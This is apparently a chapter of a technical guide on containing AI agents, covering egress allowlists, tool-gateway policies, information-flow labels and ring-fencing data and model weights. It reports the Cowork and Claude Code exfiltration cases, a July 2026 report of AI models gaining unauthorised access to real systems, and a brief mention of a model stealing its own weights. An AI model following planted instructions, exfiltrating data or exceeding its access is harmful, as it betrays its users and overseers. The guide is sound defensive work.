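An egress allowlist limits where data can go, but it does not prevent all exfiltration. If an allowed destination lets other people read, store or forward what it receives, an outsider may be able to collect the data there.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an outside researcher's report of data exfiltration from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works on files in a folder the user selects. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to run.

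Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that domain. Its fix was a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. The same check matters in a design like Microsoft's, since limiting the company's credentials does not alone stop an agent from using an outsider's. Anthropic's proxy runs inside the product's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from others. The proxy would be more secure outside the virtual machine, where code that took over the machine could not interfere with it.

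Blocking unknown destinations is still valuable. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to give Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect this, because the instruction came from the user. A network block would have stopped the transfer regardless of who gave the instruction.

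Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They attacked four open-source agent systems and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| System | Network filtering | Fetched an arbitrary web page | Sent an unauthorised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | Yes | Yes |
| Nanobot | None | Yes | Yes |
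| IronClaw | Partial, for some tools | Yes | Yes |
| NemoClaw | Full | **No** | Yes |

Only full filtering stopped the web request, and nothing stopped the message, because it went through a messaging service the agent was allowed to use. One success in three attempts is too small a sample to reliably estimate how often an attack would work, but the result fits the Cowork case. To control messages to an approved service, the lender also needs rules on recipients and content, including labels that follow sensitive data, which the next section covers.

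The model endpoint has the same limitation when an outside provider hosts the model, because the provider receives every prompt. The lender can reduce what the agent reads and limit by contract what the provider keeps, but it can't block the endpoint.

### Writing narrower entries

A domain name alone is usually too broad for an allowlist entry. For the lender's coding agent, the entries might look like this:

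| Purpose | Host | Path | Method | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read documentation | One documentation site | The manual | GET | None |
| Download packages | The lender's own package store | Approved packages | GET | A read-only identity that the proxy supplies |
| Submit code | The code-hosting site | One repository | GET and POST | A token for that repository and task |
| Call the model, if an outside company hosts it | The model provider's API | Text generation only | POST | The lender's own account |

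GET normally asks for data, while POST normally sends it. In Microsoft's format for Azure sandboxes, the package entry could be:

```yaml
defaultAction: Deny
trafficInspection: Full
rules:
- name: download-approved-packages
  match:
    host: "packages.lender.example"
    path: "/approved"
    methods: [GET]
  action:
    type: Allow
```

The first matching rule applies, so a broader rule above this one would cancel its limits. The lender should also test whether the path covers files inside `/approved`. The format has no field for the account, so the proxy has to enforce the account restriction by removing any credential the agent sends and adding the right one.

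The wildcard `*.amazonaws.com` would cover the lender's storage, but also any other AWS customer's, as PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out. The allowlist entry should name the lender's own bucket instead. When traffic reaches AWS services through a private endpoint, the endpoint policies described earlier can also check who owns the resource.

Limiting which HTTP methods an agent can use helps, but it doesn't block every way to send data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for its coding agent Codex that blocks POST and other methods that usually send data. But a GET request can carry data in its URL, and some online forms accept submissions that way. Blocking POST can also break useful work, because Git uses it even to download code. Network rules can separate downloads from uploads by URL path, because Git sends them to different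 addresses within a repository.

Some systems can also restrict which program makes the request. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound*, NemoClaw can tie an entry to one program file and verify that the file hasn't been changed. The lender could then let only Git contact the code host. But an agent that can run Git can still misuse it, so the entry would also need limits on the repository and account.

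### Package registries

Coding agents often need new software packages, but giving them access to public registries is risky because these registries accept uploads. Anyone with a free account can publish to npm, and PromptArmor warns that a hijacked agent could publish private data there as a package.

The simplest option is to install common packages in advance. Azure SRE Agent lets administrators add packages to the disk image that every sandbox starts from, so the agent doesn't have to contact a registry for them. This works well for routine tasks but not for projects with unusual requirements.

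A private package store offers more choice. The lender copies approved packages into it, scans them and lets the sandbox download but not upload. The store's server normally needs internet access to fetch updates, so an attacker who took over the server from the sandbox could use that connection. The server should have its own narrow allowlist and receive security fixes quickly. If the download service runs on a separate machine from the part that fetches updates, the sandbox never has to contact a machine with internet access.

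If agents must use public registries directly, the proxy should allow only downloads and remove any credentials from the request. Ready-made allowlists save time but can be too broad. OpenAI's list of common dependencies for Codex includes `github.com`, `docker.com` and `azure.com` alongside the registries, and a project in one programming language is unlikely to need every domain on the list. A later section describes an experiment that measured how agents performed with an allowlist of 205 domains.

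## Rules on tool calls and on where labelled data may go

An egress allowlist can't distinguish between messages sent through an approved service, but a tool gateway can. The gateway is a server between an agent and its tools. It receives each call as a tool name and named arguments, such as a recipient and a message body, and can refuse the call before the tool runs.

| Action to forbid | What a firewall can check | What a tool gateway can check |
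|---|---|---|
| Email someone outside the company through the approved mail service | The mail service's address | The recipient |
| Write to a public repository on the approved code host | The code host's address | The repository's name |
| Fetch one applicant's file during another applicant's session | The record store's address | The file number and the logged-in applicant |

A proxy that decrypts traffic can find some of these details in the raw request, but its owner has to learn each service's request format. Google's perimeter rules can also check some properties of a tool call, though only for Google's own MCP servers.

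### How Amazon's gateway judges a call

AWS's AgentCore includes a gateway that connects agents to tools through MCP. The gateway's policy feature became generally available in March 2026, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced. Its rules use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how `permit` and `forbid` rules combine:

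1. If any `forbid` rule matches the call, the gateway refuses it.
2. If no `forbid` rule matches and at least one `permit` rule does, the gateway allows it.
3. If no rule matches, the gateway refuses it.

Suppose the lender's support agent can email loan officers about difficult applications. It replies to applicants through the website, so it never needs to email an outsider. The lender could write this policy:

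```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTool___send_message",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"LENDER-GATEWAY-ARN"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support-agent"
};

forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTool___send_message",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"LENDER-GATEWAY-ARN"
)
unless {
  context.input.to like "*@lender.example"
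};
```

The `principal` is the caller, the `action` is the tool and the `resource` is the gateway. The gateway's full identifier replaces the placeholder. The caller's role comes from its login token. `context.input` holds the arguments the model supplied. The asterisk stands for any text.

The support agent now makes two calls:

| Recipient | `permit` rule | `forbid` rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
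| `amira@lender.example` | Matches | Does not match, because the address fits the pattern | Allowed |
| `amira@outside.example` | Matches | Matches | **Refused** |

If another team later adds a broader `permit` for email, the `forbid` rule will still block outside addresses. The `unless` clause grants nothing by itself, so an agent without the support role can't email anyone.

The pattern checks only the end of the text. If the mail tool accepted several addresses in one field, or had a separate field for copies, an outside address could get through. The lender should give the tool a single recipient field that accepts one address, and should also check for internal mailing lists with outside members.

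According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these rules can check only the caller's identity and the tool's inputs. A rule can check a repository's name, for example, but not whether the repository is public, unless the tool takes that as an input. The lender can permit writes to named repositories, but needs a separate control to stop anyone from making one of them public.

Identity is a more reliable input than the tool's arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model chooses the arguments but cannot alter facts in a login token. If the gateway receives the applicant's token, a rule can compare the applicant number in it with the file number in the call. That would stop the support agent from fetching one applicant's file while talking to another.

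### Mistakes in the rules

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier calls, which makes its rules easier to analyse mathematically. AWS uses this to find rules that can never allow a call, rules that always allow one and rules that conflict. AWS can also compare two versions of a policy. In one AWS example, adding a condition to an `unless` clause allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old policy blocked, even though the change looks like a tighter limit on discounts.

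This analysis can't show whether a consistent rule matches what its author wanted. The policy in AWS's Cedar tutorial is meant to allow refunds of $500 or less, but its condition is `amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that none of the enforcement mechanisms dealt with mistakes by the person who writes the rules.

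Rules are also weak if a tool accepts free-form commands, because the gateway has only a string of text to check. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, of which 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. Narrow tools with a few named arguments, each limited to known values, are safer.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The lender's mail rule lets the agent send any text to a loan officer, because the gateway doesn't track where the text came from. Rules in Dogwood, a newer AWS policy language that extends Cedar, can depend on earlier calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples such as requiring an approval before a transfer or keeping a running total under a budget. With Dogwood, the lender could forbid messages to outsiders once the agent has read an applicant's file.

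InfoQ (2026) reports several drawbacks. Evaluation can take longer as the record of events grows, and a rule that works when calls arrive in sequence can fail when an agent makes several at once. AWS's mathematical analysis doesn't cover conditions on earlier calls. These rules also use only events from the current session, so they couldn't enforce the lender's daily cap on files across many sessions.

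A history rule is also imprecise. After the agent reads one file, the rule blocks every later message to an outsider, even those that use nothing from the file.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to the data itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use a secrecy label that lists who may read an item and a source label that marks it as trusted or untrusted. Data derived from two items inherits labels from both:

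- Its permitted readers are the people who may read both items. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.
- Its source is trusted only if both items are trusted.

The software that runs the agent's loop checks the labels before each tool call. It allows a message only if every recipient is a permitted reader. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

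Suppose the lender wants its support agent to check applicants' employers online, and has added a narrow flow to its zone map to allow this. The agent reads an employer's web page and then an applicant's income record. The page contains hidden instructions to send the record to an outside address.

| Data | Permitted readers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's web page | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Applicant's income record | The applicant and the loan team | Trusted |
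| Anything the model writes after reading both | The applicant and the loan team | Untrusted |

The model's output gets the combined labels of its inputs because the software can't reliably determine which input influenced which words. If the agent tries to message the outside address, the secrecy check blocks the call because the outsider is not a permitted reader. The source check also blocks it if the lender classes sending a message as a consequential action.

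If the agent instead tries to message a loan officer, the call passes the secrecy check. The source check still blocks it, even though the officer may need the message.

The order in which the agent reads things also matters. If it had read the record first, its request for the web page would have carried the record's secrecy label. A strict rule would block that request, because a web address can carry data out.

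### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, avoids some of these refusals. It stores the web page in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and puts a summary in another variable, which keeps the page's labels. The planning model can then send that summary to the loan officer without reading the page.

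Hidden text can still cause the second model to write a false summary, but it can't change the recipient. If the planning model needs a fact from the page, the lender can limit the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room to pass on an instruction.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also uses two models but fixes the plan at the start. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

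1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The second model extracts values from untrusted data.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. A policy checks the tags before each tool call.

CaMeL needs the tags because an attacker may be able to redirect a message without changing the plan, for example by altering an email address in a document. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's choice of Python because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to work out, before a program runs, where its data will go.

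*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task from the user's request. The rules cover tool names and arguments, and Progent blocks any call they don't allow, but it doesn't label data. The language model can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent finds that the user's Slack name is alice, a new rule might limit Slack messages to alice.

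A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. A hidden instruction might lead the language model to propose a dangerous permission, but Progent won't grant it without approval.

### Results on the original benchmark

The developers of all three systems tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL brought attack success close to zero. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL also lowered task success by several percentage points and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

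| System | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | Completed tasks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Close to zero | Several percentage points fewer |
| FIDES | None, down from 152 | 50%, down from 84% |
| Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About the same |

The FIDES and Progent results are for agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The FIDES figures exclude attacks that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The task figures give the benchmark's four environments equal weight.

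FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules, which is the comparison Costa and colleagues emphasise, but 34 points fewer than an ordinary agent without rules. Some of this loss was intentional. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the source check is meant to prevent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 points.

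Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from tests that automatically approved every proposed expansion, so its approval step gave no protection. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer's workload might be manageable. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

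### Defences that refuse too much

AgentDojo suits defences that rely on an early plan, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new data. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require this and include a useful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in on a checkout page. They combined these with planted attacks to make 560 test cases.

These are some of their results with GPT-4o:

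| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| CaMeL | **0%** | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT, which can revise its initial rules | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| ProtectAI, a classifier | **0%** | 1% | 1% |
| PromptGuard2, a classifier | 60% | 21% | 27% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because it completed no tasks, as its program could not adapt to what the agent found. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from a large set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of tasks when there was no attack.

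Li and colleagues told agents not to ask users for confirmation, so the benchmark results don't show how well the defences work when a person can help. They acknowledge that their attacks are fairly weak against the latest models, which makes the benchmark better at measuring excessive refusals than security. Three of the researchers also helped develop DRIFT, which performed best among the defences that restrict an agent's actions. They did not test FIDES, but it would probably perform poorly on tasks that require following instructions from untrusted sources.

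These results favour strict rules for the lender's support agent, which needs only a few known operations. Similar rules would probably interrupt the coding agent much more, because it often has to change its plan. The lender may do better to give that agent more freedom inside a sandbox with no customer data.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same call and context. A classifier estimates how likely it is that a text contains an attack or sensitive data, so it can miss cases and raise false alarms. Shi and colleagues tested three attack detectors on AgentDojo and found high rates of both errors. Li and colleagues found that two classifiers had trouble distinguishing useful instructions from malicious ones. When PromptGuard2 detected an attack, it discarded the tool's entire output, including information the agent needed for its task.

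The AgentCore gateway can combine the two approaches. Since June 2026, its policies can use Bedrock Guardrails, which are classifiers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) explains that they can check both the inputs and the outputs of tools. The classifier's score is an estimate, and a Cedar rule sets the fixed threshold at which the gateway refuses a call, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes.

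The lender should use classifiers only to add refusals, never to grant permission. That way, the fixed rule on recipients still applies if a classifier misses an attack. A classifier might also catch something the rule would not, such as a password in a message to an approved recipient.

### When the labels are wrong or too strict

Information-flow control depends on correct labels. To test FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks targeted, but a company has no list of the fields attackers will target. If the lender marked applicants' uploaded letters as trusted, hidden instructions in them would pass the source check. Unlabelled data should get the strictest label, and the lender's file stores and databases need to keep the labels when an agent saves its work.

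Labels also don't cover everything an outsider could infer. If the agent opened one page of a public website after approving a loan and a different page after rejecting it, the site's owner might learn the outcome even though no record left the company. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect signals, because that would prevent most outside calls once the agent had read anything secret.

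Combining data can quickly leave no one allowed to receive the result. Suppose only Ana and the loan team may read Ana's file, and only Ben and the loan team may read Ben's. A report based on both files can go only to the loan team, even if it contains just the number of approved loans. Untrusted sources similarly restrict later actions. When Costa and colleagues applied their rules to an ordinary agent, its success on Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%.

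The lender could use a small trusted program to count the approved loans and give the total a less restrictive label. Such a program should produce only a fixed type of result. If it could relabel any text, a hijacked agent might use it to release whole files.

### Calls that miss the gateway

AWS's rules apply only to traffic that passes through the gateway. The gateway hides from the agent any tool it would always refuse, but this doesn't stop code in the runtime from contacting a service directly. Progent has a similar gap when it runs as a separate proxy, because it can't check tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's own software, but the check is then easier to tamper with if the agent can change that software.

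The lender should keep the tools' credentials behind the gateway and use network rules to block direct routes from the runtime to the tools. As with the Kubernetes policies, only a central platform team should be able to change the gateway's rules.

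## Ring-fencing the most valuable workloads

Allowlists, tool gateways and perimeter policies mostly depend on systems shared across the company. Someone who takes over the production account, or the directory that holds everyone's logins, may be able to switch off several of these controls at once. A ring-fence is a stricter boundary around the most valuable workloads, with its own accounts, networks, keys and entry point, so that it still works after a failure elsewhere. The lender would build one around zone C, which holds applicants' identity documents and bank details.

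### Building the fence

Ring-fencing starts with putting the most valuable workloads in a separate cloud account that contains nothing else. On AWS, an agent in the production account can't read files in the separate account by default, even if its production role is far too permissive. Putting the separate account in a second organisation is safer still, because whoever controls an organisation's management account can remove the SCPs on its member accounts and can usually get administrator access to them. The workloads would then stay protected if someone took over the first organisation. A second organisation also adds work, because rules that compare organisation identifiers, like the lender's SCP on uploads, would treat the account as external and might need exceptions.

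Neither arrangement helps if the cloud provider's own security fails. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's models are at most as secure as the providers that host them. That premise applies to any cloud customer, although the conclusion in the essay's title is contested.

The account then needs its own encryption keys and its own administrators. Reading a file takes two permissions, one for the storage and one for the key, so if someone makes a bucket public by mistake, strangers can't read the files. The administrators should log in separately from the rest of the company, so that a stolen production password doesn't work here. One dishonest or deceived administrator could still do great harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a control for this risk, in which an employee who needs access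 to the company's model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

The ring-fenced network should have no route to the internet, so that malicious code in a software package or an uploaded document can't send what it finds to an outside address. Databricks' *Data exfiltration protection*, guidance from a data platform vendor, combines private networks with limits on which storage accounts a workload can reach. Those limits matter because data can also be copied out through the cloud provider's own services, as in the BigQuery example. The lender should also test that the network can't reach the internet. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026),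 the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment.

No agent should have standing access, which is permission that remains in place when no task needs it. ekr (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, states that nobody knows how to secure agentic systems completely. The lender's support agent reads applicants' documents all day, so the lender should assume that someone will eventually hijack it. If the agent's permission to ask about a file comes from the applicant's login and ends with the session, someone who steals only the agent's own credential can't use it to ask about any file.

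During a session, the agent should reach the fenced data only through a broker, a small program inside the fence that accepts a short list of requests, checks who is asking and for whom, and returns only the fields each request needs. An agent hijacked mid-session can then misuse one applicant's file but can't reach the others. Attackers can send requests to the broker, so it should contain as little code as possible and no language model. For protecting model weights from state hackers, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, goes further and recommends an entry point made of simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code.

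Backups and logs belong in other accounts, where the fence's administrators can't delete them. Separate backups, which PocketOS lacked, would let the lender recover even if someone took over the fence, and separate logs would show what the intruder did. For logs, RAND suggests a one-way hardware link to an isolated network.

A backup is a full copy of the most valuable data, and an attacker needs only the least protected copy. The lender should encrypt backups with a key held by a third group, so that the backup administrators can't read them and they can still be decrypted if the ring-fenced environment is lost. Log entries should record which file an agent read without repeating the file's contents.

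After moving the data in, the lender has to find and delete the old copies. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that AI developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops, which a ring fence doesn't protect.

### Using the data without holding it

A broker suits the support agent, but other agents need different ways to work with protected data.

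| Method | What happens | Agent it suits | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | The agent sends an approved query and gets an answer | Support agent | Open-ended searches, questions nobody foresaw, analysis of the whole collection |
| Masked or synthetic copy | The agent gets records with identifying details removed, or invented records with similar patterns | Coding agent | Anything that needs true values, such as answering an applicant or tracing a fault in one unusual record |
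| Computation inside the fence | The agent's program goes to the data, and only a checked result comes out | Loan-analysis agent | Browsing through records, quick trial and error, use of outside tools |

A broker that allows overly general queries can leak all the data it protects, a little at a time. RAND's example is code that returns a single number from a model's weights, which someone can run once for every position until they have the whole file. The lender's daily cap on files limits such repetition.

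The lender can mask data when someone queries it or when someone copies it. Databricks column masks and row filters hide values or whole records at query time, so the originals stay inside the fence and the lender can correct a faulty mask for all later queries. A mistake in a masked copy is harder to undo because the data has already left. Removing names is often not enough, since a birth date, a postcode and a loan amount may together fit only one person. Invented records reduce that risk, but they contain only the patterns that someone built into them, so a test can pass on invented records and fail on real ones.

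Moving the computation inside takes more preparation. The agent writes a program without seeing the data, and someone reviews the program before it runs inside the fence. The program releases a result of a fixed type and size, such as a table of averages, which leaves no room for whole records. If the agent has to read the records itself, its model must also run inside the fence.

RAND describes two ways to ring-fence research on model weights. Researchers can run any code under a cap on total output, or work freely on isolated computers in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. The room allows the most flexible work, but it costs more and is hard to scale. Many research tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, don't fit either option, or a broker, because they give users full access to the weights.

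### Model weights as the extreme case

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Someone who steals them can run the model on other computers without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. Weights are unusually easy to ring-fence because they are very large and most people who use a model never need a copy.

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for weights. These are the top three:

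| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main limit on taking weights out | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A vetted interface, a cap on output (for example, 1% of the weights' size a year) or an isolated network | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A hardware cap on all output (for example, 5% a year) | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use | 8 |

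The 5% cap covers every connection out of the protected site, while the 1% cap covers only researchers who run their own code, so the 1% cap is not necessarily stricter. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3.

### How long a theft would take

The shortest possible transfer time is the size of the data divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits per second, sending it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice the transfer.

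A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume that 4 bits of each number are enough for a useful copy. If the original uses 16 bits, stealing that copy would take 23 days instead of 93. RAND also warns that even a quarter of a model made of many specialised parts might be dangerous, and stealing that much would take about six days. It therefore suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

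An organisation has to add up all its quotas before it relies on any of them, because caps that are small individually can be too loose in total. In one of RAND's examples, a connection limited to 400 kilobytes an hour releases about 3.5 gigabytes a year, well under 1% of a one-terabyte model. But RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model.

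A strict cap also limits legitimate use. For a one-terabyte model, a cap of 5% a year averages about 13 kilobits per second. If a token takes four bytes, that allows about 400 tokens per second across all users. Compression would help, but a popular public service would still need far more. This may partly explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about caps. Some thought them very useful with little effect on legitimate work, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it.

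Caps do much less for small data. Suppose the lender has 200,000 applicants, with 5 megabytes of scanned documents and 200 bytes of contact and bank details for each:

| Data | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 13 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scanned documents | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days | 20 years |
| Customer list with bank details | 40 megabytes | 0.03 seconds | **5 minutes** | **7 hours** |
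| One secret key | 32 bytes | Under a microsecond | Under a millisecond | 0.02 seconds |

Even if a cap on data volume is low enough that copying the scans would take months, the much smaller customer list can leave in minutes. The lender's daily cap on files protects the list better, because it counts applicants' records whatever their size. A cap can't protect a secret key, because even one release is too many, so the lender needs a service that uses the key for the agent without revealing it, like Microsoft's credential proxy for Azure SRE Agent.

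### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections first applied to its model Claude Opus 4. The limits restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights. Anthropic called them preliminary and published no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. To set the limits, Anthropic had to learn what data was leaving and how, which had already improved its ability to detect attacks.

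ASL-3 covers attacks by criminals, corporate spies and some insiders, but not by state hackers who specifically target the company. In the same month, Anthropic changed its policy to also exclude all "sophisticated insiders", which it defines to include anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights. A bandwidth cap would be especially useful against these people, since they can already pass the access checks.

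Anthropic described the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, but its plans for these have changed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records a small project to simulate isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September 2026. In May, it said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype, mostly to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the physical security that such a network would need. In the roadmap, Anthropic also promises protections at least as rigorous as those of February 2026, although the tools may change.

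### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) turns RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. The preliminary draft, dated March, bans all external network connections, including to the internet. Several buildings can share the SL5 network through encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

Inside this network, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave stays within one building and denies all code by default, except tested and signed code. This rules out interactive programming. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

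The standard is mainly for companies whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a model runs inside an enclave, but the experiments it writes run in confined machines in the wider SL5 network. This lets researchers try code that hasn't passed a full human review while keeping it away from the weights.

The speed limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the outputs by removing the model's reasoning before a reply leaves the enclave, or by combining results, and call for other controls if the outputs are still too large compared with the weights.

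Under this design, a model inside the network can't serve the public, and training one model across several sites may become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the links between buildings could withstand a state attacker. This version also has no measures specifically for a model that tries to steal its own weights, although many of the defences against states would help.

The lender can't cut itself off from its applicants, so the full standard would not suit it. It could still use the inner part of the design, with only signed code in zone C and a hardware limit on what leaves.

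### How fences decay

A series of reasonable requests, often made for convenience, can weaken a fence. A common one is to let the fence's administrators sign in through the company directory. Anyone who can reset a password there may then be able to sign in as an administrator. Suppose the fence has six administrators, 30 help-desk staff can reset their passwords, and 150 engineers can change the broker's code without a second approval. The lender might believe that six people control its most valuable workloads when 186 do.

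Security scanners and performance monitors often run on every machine with permission to read almost everything. Some also accept commands from a central console, so whoever controls the console can reach inside the ring-fenced environment. It is safer for that environment to send out selected events and accept no commands in return.

Deployment pipelines, which test and install new software automatically, are harder to avoid because the broker needs updates. The lender's zone map forbids any flow from development to the crown jewels, so the lender should add one narrow flow in which the fence's own administrators check the signature on a reviewed version and install it. Giving the company's release system permanent access inside the fence would be easier, but anyone who controlled that system, including a hijacked agent, could then replace the broker.

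Emergency access does lasting damage when nobody withdraws it. An engineer who gets full access to fix a fault one night may still have it a year later, and so may an agent that works under the engineer's identity. Each grant should expire by default, as in Anthropic's system for weights. (The next section covers the break-glass procedure.)

Even a company that invests heavily in security faces these problems. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. A key like this lets someone use a model without giving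 them its weights, but the flaw was on platforms that an earlier Anthropic safety report had not considered a source of risk.

To find such routes, the lender should regularly list every person, agent and program that can read the data, change the code around it, restore a backup, or take over an account that can do any of these. It should then explain any name that was not on the previous list.

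### A few strong fences or the same controls everywhere

Few companies could practically require two people to approve every file access or cut every system off from the internet, but they can apply these controls to one or two data stores. Ring-fencing those stores also limits the damage from mistakes elsewhere in the company, which will probably always occur.

Some argue for uniform controls because attackers look for the weakest point. Anthropic gave this reason for making many smaller security improvements across the company. In May 2026 it moved resources to that work from the isolated-network project because it expected a greater safety benefit. RAND's interviews offer some support, since the experts disagreed most about the costly measures at the higher levels but overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run basic infrastructure was important.

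Some valuable information also can't be fenced off in one place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND points out that a company can keep its weights in one place, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people.

A strong fence around the lender's customer data is worthwhile because the data can sit in one store that the support agent uses in only a few ways. Before building the fence, the lender should secure the login, release and monitoring systems it depends on. But the coding agent reads and changes the lender's source code all day, so consistent controls throughout development would probably protect that code better than a fence with constant exceptions.

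## Switching the rules on and handling exceptions

A rule that stops a hijacked agent from copying customer records can also stop a quarter-end report or a software release. Google Cloud's *Best practices for enabling VPC Service Controls* warns that careless activation can break applications and could cause an outage. Companies therefore switch rules on in stages. Where the cloud provider allows it, they begin with a trial that only records what a rule would have blocked.

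### The order of a rollout

The lender could introduce its ban on uploads to outside accounts in this order:

1. Log which identities already send data to outside accounts, and find out why.
2. Simulate the rule and list what it would have refused.
3. Redesign each legitimate flow that the rule would break, or approve an exception for it.
4. Enforce the rule on a test group.
5. Widen enforcement a few accounts at a time.
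6. Apply the rule automatically to every new account.

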